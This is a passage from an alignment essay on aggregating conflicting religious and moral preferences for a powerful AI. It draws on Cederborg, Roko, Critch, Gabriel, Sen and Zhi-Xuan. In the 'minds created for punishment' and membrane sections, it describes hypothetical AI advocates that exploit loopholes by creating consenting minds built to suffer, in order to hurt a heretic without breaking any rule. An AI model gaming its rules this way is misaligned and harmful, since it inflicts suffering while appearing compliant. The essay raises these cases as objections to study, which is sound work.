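A comment under Arbital's article on CEV, apparently by Paul Christiano, raises a more general problem. If people wanted only happy, normal lives, enough economic growth could satisfy nearly all of them. But many people also care about the rest of the world, and fulfilling any such wish takes resources that someone else wants for their own wishes.

Suppose A and B each want to fill as many galaxies as possible with worshippers of their own faith. Having more galaxies to divide would give both of them more, but each one that B gets would still be one that A doesn't. The comment adds that these wishes about the world are the really important ones for someone who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone.

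A more hopeful comment on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* argues that people's "amoral" preferences tend to be about their own lives rather than about how matter is distributed across the universe. It adds that the universe's resources are so abundant that people could simply live different sorts of lives.

Both comments could be right, because religious wishes about other people are usually moral ones. Dividing the galaxies is at least a workable compromise between two faiths that each want more worshippers. It offers much less to a member of A who wants no false worship anywhere, because false worship would continue outside A's domain.

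### Children and people who leave

Nobody chooses the domain they are born in. Roko cites an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about Archipelago, an imaginary world of self-governing communities under a limited central government. Alexander admits that an abused child may not know escape is possible, or may feel that leaving would betray the family. As a practical solution, he proposes that the central government enforce strict laws on child-rearing and send someone to teach every child a class about the other communities, including where to go to ask to leave.

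Such a class is far better for the child than a tutor that quietly steers them away from every doubt. However, parents who wanted to keep their children in the faith may have moved to a separate domain to avoid it. Someone also has to write the syllabus, and a lesson that presents law A as one way of life among many contradicts what A's parents believe about it. But one class may also have little effect on a child raised entirely among believers.

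The designers must also decide what a child owns. If the AI redivides resources equally in each generation, a faith can gain by having more children. Suppose A doubles in size every generation and the other groups stay the same. After five generations, B's share of the town's resources falls from 39% to about 2%. If A's children instead have to live on what their parents had, each person in the fifth generation gets 1/32 of a founder's share, although they had no say in how large their generation would be.

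An adult who loses their faith and wants to leave a religious community needs somewhere to go and something to live on. If they can take their share out of the common pool, every departure leaves the remaining members poorer, which gives the community a reason to discourage leaving. If they can't, they may be too poor to leave. Even if the AI allows the move and pays for it, a parent might have to choose between staying in a religion they no longer believe in and losing contact with their children, because the family can't live in two domains at once.

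### Minds created for punishment

F can't reach the other residents from a separate domain, but F might be able to create someone else to punish. Cederborg's main objection in the ELYSIUM discussion is an example. Bob doesn't want anyone to suffer and would prefer a world without heretics. But he thinks an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist, and he wants an ethical AI to build his utopia. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's Advocate looks for a way to hurt him within the rules.

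The Advocate works out who Steve would become under particular circumstances and creates that person, OldSteve. OldSteve believes he has a duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. The Advocate has designed his mind so that its own workings make him suffer horribly, though nobody tortures him. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself and is horrified. The Advocate can make many slightly different copies and keep them alive for a long time.

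Roko replied that this would be a problem only if Advocates were vastly more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. But Cederborg had already assumed perfect enforcement, and he seems to be right that it wouldn't help, because the Advocate hasn't broken a rule.

Roko then suggested a "cosmic block", which would let people prevent other utopias from knowing about them. Bob's Advocate couldn't plan to hurt Steve if it didn't know he existed. But Bob remembers Steve, so the AI would have to delete those memories, along with every conversation Bob ever had about him. Cederborg points out that two friends might then no longer know why they once nearly stopped speaking. The Advocate would still want to punish heretics, and a clever one might find Steve through the traces he had left on other people. The block would also interfere with Alexander's class, because people can't move to a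 community they have never heard of.

Roko conceded that no sharp line separates people who unwisely consent to torture from people who willingly submit to others. In this view, the neatest boundary is informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable.

Consent is weak protection here because the Advocate chooses whom to ask. An ordinary person asked to do something terrible will probably refuse, but some possible minds would agree to almost anything, and the Advocate could create those. A ban on creating new minds would prevent this, but it would also rule out children and companions who would have enjoyed their lives. The misery test is more promising, since a mind that suffers would fail it even if it consented.

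### Protecting people's boundaries

Some writers have used the idea of a membrane to look for a more general definition of leaving someone alone. *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* starts with a bacterium, whose membrane protects its internal processes. Similarly, a nation defends its borders, and a person filters the information that enters their mind. AI Alignment Forum's *Boundaries / Membranes* quotes Andrew Critch's definition of a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions of a physical or abstract space. His examples include skin, a fence around a yard and a computer firewall.

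On this approach, the AI's job is to keep others from crossing your boundary, so it doesn't need to know what is good for you. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, Dalrymple's favourite version of this goal in 2023 was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings", which he considered much less ambitious than giving an AI human values. Critch argues in *«Boundaries», Part 1* that boundaries are missing from the axioms of bargaining theory.

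The safest baseline for bargaining forbade harm, but A and B disagreed about what counts as harm. Boundaries suggest a definition that doesn't depend on whose religion is true. If B runs a school for its own children, it doesn't cross the boundary of anyone in A. (The definition is less helpful when the parents belong to different faiths, since both of them claim the right to decide what enters the child's mind.)

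The mathematics is unfinished. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Dalrymple says the current version relies on a single clock for the whole world, which is clearly inadequate. He also doesn't see how to fill in the details of Critch's more ambitious "boundary protocols".

Cederborg thinks even a perfect membrane would leave people unsafe. In *A necessary membrane formalism feature*, he imagines a membrane around a person called Steve, so strict that the AI can't affect anything Steve does or experiences, or get any information from inside it. The AI could still create minds that Steve cares about, hurt them and never tell him. It wouldn't need to examine Steve to learn which minds he would care about, because somebody who knew him before the AI existed could remember enough about him. The AI could do this while sincerely trying to respect Steve's membrane.

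The designers could forbid this particular trick, but Cederborg expects a clever AI to find others that no human would think of. He would therefore extend the membrane to cover the step where an AI adopts preferences about Steve, which amounts to his rule for filtering such preferences. He doesn't extend it to everything Steve cares about, because two people may care deeply about how the AI treats the same historical monument. The town's hill is such a monument, so drawing a boundary around each person doesn't settle who should have it.

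His criticism applies most clearly to an AI that also serves somebody who wants to hurt Steve. An AI that only defended boundaries would have no motive to hurt Steve. But if it defended only beings that already existed when it started running, it would also have no reason to rescue OldSteve.

### Rules that people accept for different reasons

People who have to share a hill or raise a child together need common rules as well as boundaries. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel asks how people who disagree about morality could choose fair principles for AI. He doesn't try to establish which morality is true.

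One possibility is what John Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same rules for different reasons. Gabriel suggests human rights, which people can defend from within African, Islamic, Confucian and Western traditions. In the town, A might support tolerance because it learns from its scripture that forced faith is worthless, B because it believes only God may judge, and the residents without a religion because they value freedom.

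Everybody here expects the same result from tolerance, so their agreement isn't spurious, as it was among the bridge's supporters. But it would be spurious if A's members supported tolerance only because they thought everyone would convert within 50 years. They would want new rules once the conversions didn't happen.

Rawls wanted agreement only among reasonable people, roughly those who will keep to fair terms if others do and who accept that sincere people can disagree about religion. This removes F's veto. Cederborg goes further in *A necessary membrane formalism feature* and argues that there is good reason to reject a proposal if a fanatic who demands that an AI hurt most people is happy with it.

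Deciding who else is unreasonable is much harder. Pew's 2013 figures imply that about 60% of Muslims in Afghanistan wanted sharia to be official law and to bind non-Muslims too. If wanting this disqualifies people, the consensus leaves out most of the population it is supposed to cover. Using human rights as the standard doesn't avoid the problem, because governments have disagreed about those too. Saudi Arabia abstained when the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, partly because the declaration includes a right to change one's religion.

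Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing who they will be or what they will believe. If you had an equal chance of being any of the town's residents, you would rank the options by their average points and choose tolerance. You would also choose tolerance if you looked only at the worst-off resident, who gets 0 points under tolerance and −50 under either law.

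Averaging behind the veil gives the same ranking as adding up everyone's utilities, so it would also allow one heretic to be punished because 99 spectators enjoy it. Looking only at the worst-off resident would protect the heretic, but a single zealot could decide the result. If one member of A found tolerance unbearable and rated it at −51, the worst-off resident would be slightly better off under law A, and the AI would impose it. Rawls avoided this by comparing people's liberties, opportunities and incomes rather than their satisfaction. If the designers did the same, they would have to choose which goods to compare, and a member of A might ask why they included income but not salvation.

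A believer may also reject the veil itself, because they would have to choose as if they didn't know what they consider the most important fact in the world. Cederborg argues that two fanatics who regard each other as heretics could not agree behind any veil unless it turned them into different people with a new morality.

Gabriel's remaining option is a democratic procedure. The AI companies' public exercises are small experiments in this. Discussion before a vote can change people's minds, but if it doesn't, the majority still gets its way. One reader of *A necessary membrane formalism feature* would settle for a political compromise that is widely, though not unanimously, acceptable. That is probably the most any real procedure can achieve, and what happens to the people who reject the compromise depends on the terms it sets for them.

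### Acting only on clear preferences

An AI might not need a complete ranking of possible futures. In *Aligned with Whom?* (2022), Anton Korinek and Avital Balwit discuss using a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. The AI would act only where society's preference is clear.

Amartya Sen worked out one way to build such an ordering in 1970. Suppose the town's residents can't agree on how to compare one another's points, but agree that nobody's points should count more than 50 times as much as anyone else's. The AI treats a preference as clear only if the same option has the higher total under every set of weights within that limit.

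Law A would beat tolerance only if the members of A counted for about 56 times as much as everyone else. The factor is 91 for law B and nearly 10,000 for punishment. So the AI chooses tolerance even though the residents never agree on the weights. This improves on Harsanyi's sum, which can't rank anything until somebody has chosen the weights.

The ordering doesn't help decide who gets the hill, however. Giving it to A adds 51 × 20 = 1,020 points and giving it to B adds 780, but giving it to B is better if each of its members counts for more than about 1.3 times as much as a member of A. The AI therefore needs another rule. If it leaves things as they are, whoever occupies the hill today keeps it. If it stands aside completely, the two faiths may fight over it. It could toss a coin, but somebody would have to decide that a coin toss is fair.

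People could also dispute the limit. If the members of A persuaded the designers to allow weights of up to 60 instead of 50, the AI would no longer have a clear preference between tolerance and law A, so the default would apply, as it does under a supermajority rule. The members would only have to convince the designers that they can't rule out a weight of 60, not that A's members do matter 60 times as much.

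### Standards for each job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and change them as they learn, reflect and adapt to what is available. Someone who has spent her life under law A may prefer it because she has never had anything else. If she moved away, she might come to prefer freedom, even without learning any particular fact. An AI that looks only at preferences can't tell which of her two preferences to serve.

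Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people who rate chatbots already judge mostly whether an answer is helpful, harmless and truthful, rather than reporting what they would personally enjoy. The ratings are evidence about what makes a good answer, and the researchers would make that standard the AI's explicit target.

The standard for a general-purpose assistant is what a good assistant would do. It would admit that it isn't sure what you want. When you have to choose between things that are hard to compare, it would help you understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It would let your values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people. It might talk you out of hurting someone in anger and refuse to do the harm itself, so F's assistant would not help punish the neighbours.

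AI systems with different jobs would follow different standards, and the people concerned would negotiate each standard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer many systems to one because finding the best plan for all of humanity is computationally intractable, developers with different interests are unlikely to adopt a common goal, and people want AI for different purposes.

Much of the town's life can be handled this way, without adding up anyone's points. A and B can agree that a good nurse treats every patient with equal care, though they disagree about what happens to patients after they die. The AI in each temple can answer questions according to that temple's law.

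But people disagree about how some jobs should be done because of religion. A parent in A thinks a good teacher passes on the faith, while a resident without a religion thinks a good teacher encourages children to question it. If one parent leaves the faith and an AI judge has to decide where their child lives, it can't rely on a shared idea of what a good judge does, because the parents disagree about that.

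Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that "all relevant stakeholders" should agree on the standards. If this includes F, F can reject any standard that forbids punishment. If it excludes F, somebody has to say why, which brings back the question of who is reasonable. They present their arguments as a research agenda and don't claim to settle such cases.

### What the residents receive

The table assumes that the rules in both proposals hold and that neither needs F's consent.

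| Resident | Separate domains | Agreed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Member of A | Law A among fellow believers: 10 points, or 9 if they mind how other domains live | Law A in their own lives: 9 points |
| Member of B | Law B among fellow believers: 10 points, or 9 if they mind how other domains live | Law B in their own lives: 9 points |
| Resident without a religion | A domain without religious law: 10 points | Freedom from both laws: 10 points |
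| F | Nobody to punish: 0 points, or more if F may create victims | Nobody to punish: 0 points |

The points leave out the hill, which can go to only one faith if sharing defiles it. They also leave out children and created minds, who weren't in the town when the residents gave their ratings. Domains put both groups at greater risk because outsiders see less of what happens inside a domain.

### Who enforces the rules

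If one superintelligence enforces the rules, the rules are in effect its goal, so the designers are again choosing a goal for everyone, though it can be a modest one. The reader who favoured a compromise in the membrane discussion wants the smallest world government that could prevent a catastrophe, with today's nations making their own laws under it. That government would use powerful AI as a tool instead of handing control to it.

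Even a small set of rules needs interpretation. An enforcer that follows the text exactly will let OldSteve suffer, because no rule forbids his suffering. An enforcer that may stop anything it considers cruel could save him, but it could also close A's schools on the same grounds. Roko suggests that AI-assisted negotiation could produce the rules. Cederborg answers that the result would depend on the negotiation's baseline, as it did in the parliament.

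Many AI systems of similar strength might keep one another in check. The members of A would then still risk a feud if they broke the agreement, so they would probably keep it even if they didn't much like it.

But if every resident has a powerful AI, so does F, unless somebody makes sure that F can only get one that refuses to do harm. The threat of retaliation wouldn't deter F, who would accept any cost to punish the others. If attacking is easier than defending, one harmful AI among 100 could be enough to upset the balance. The balance would also fail if A's systems became far more powerful than everyone else's. The members of A, who would still rate law A one point higher than tolerance, could then break the agreement without risk.
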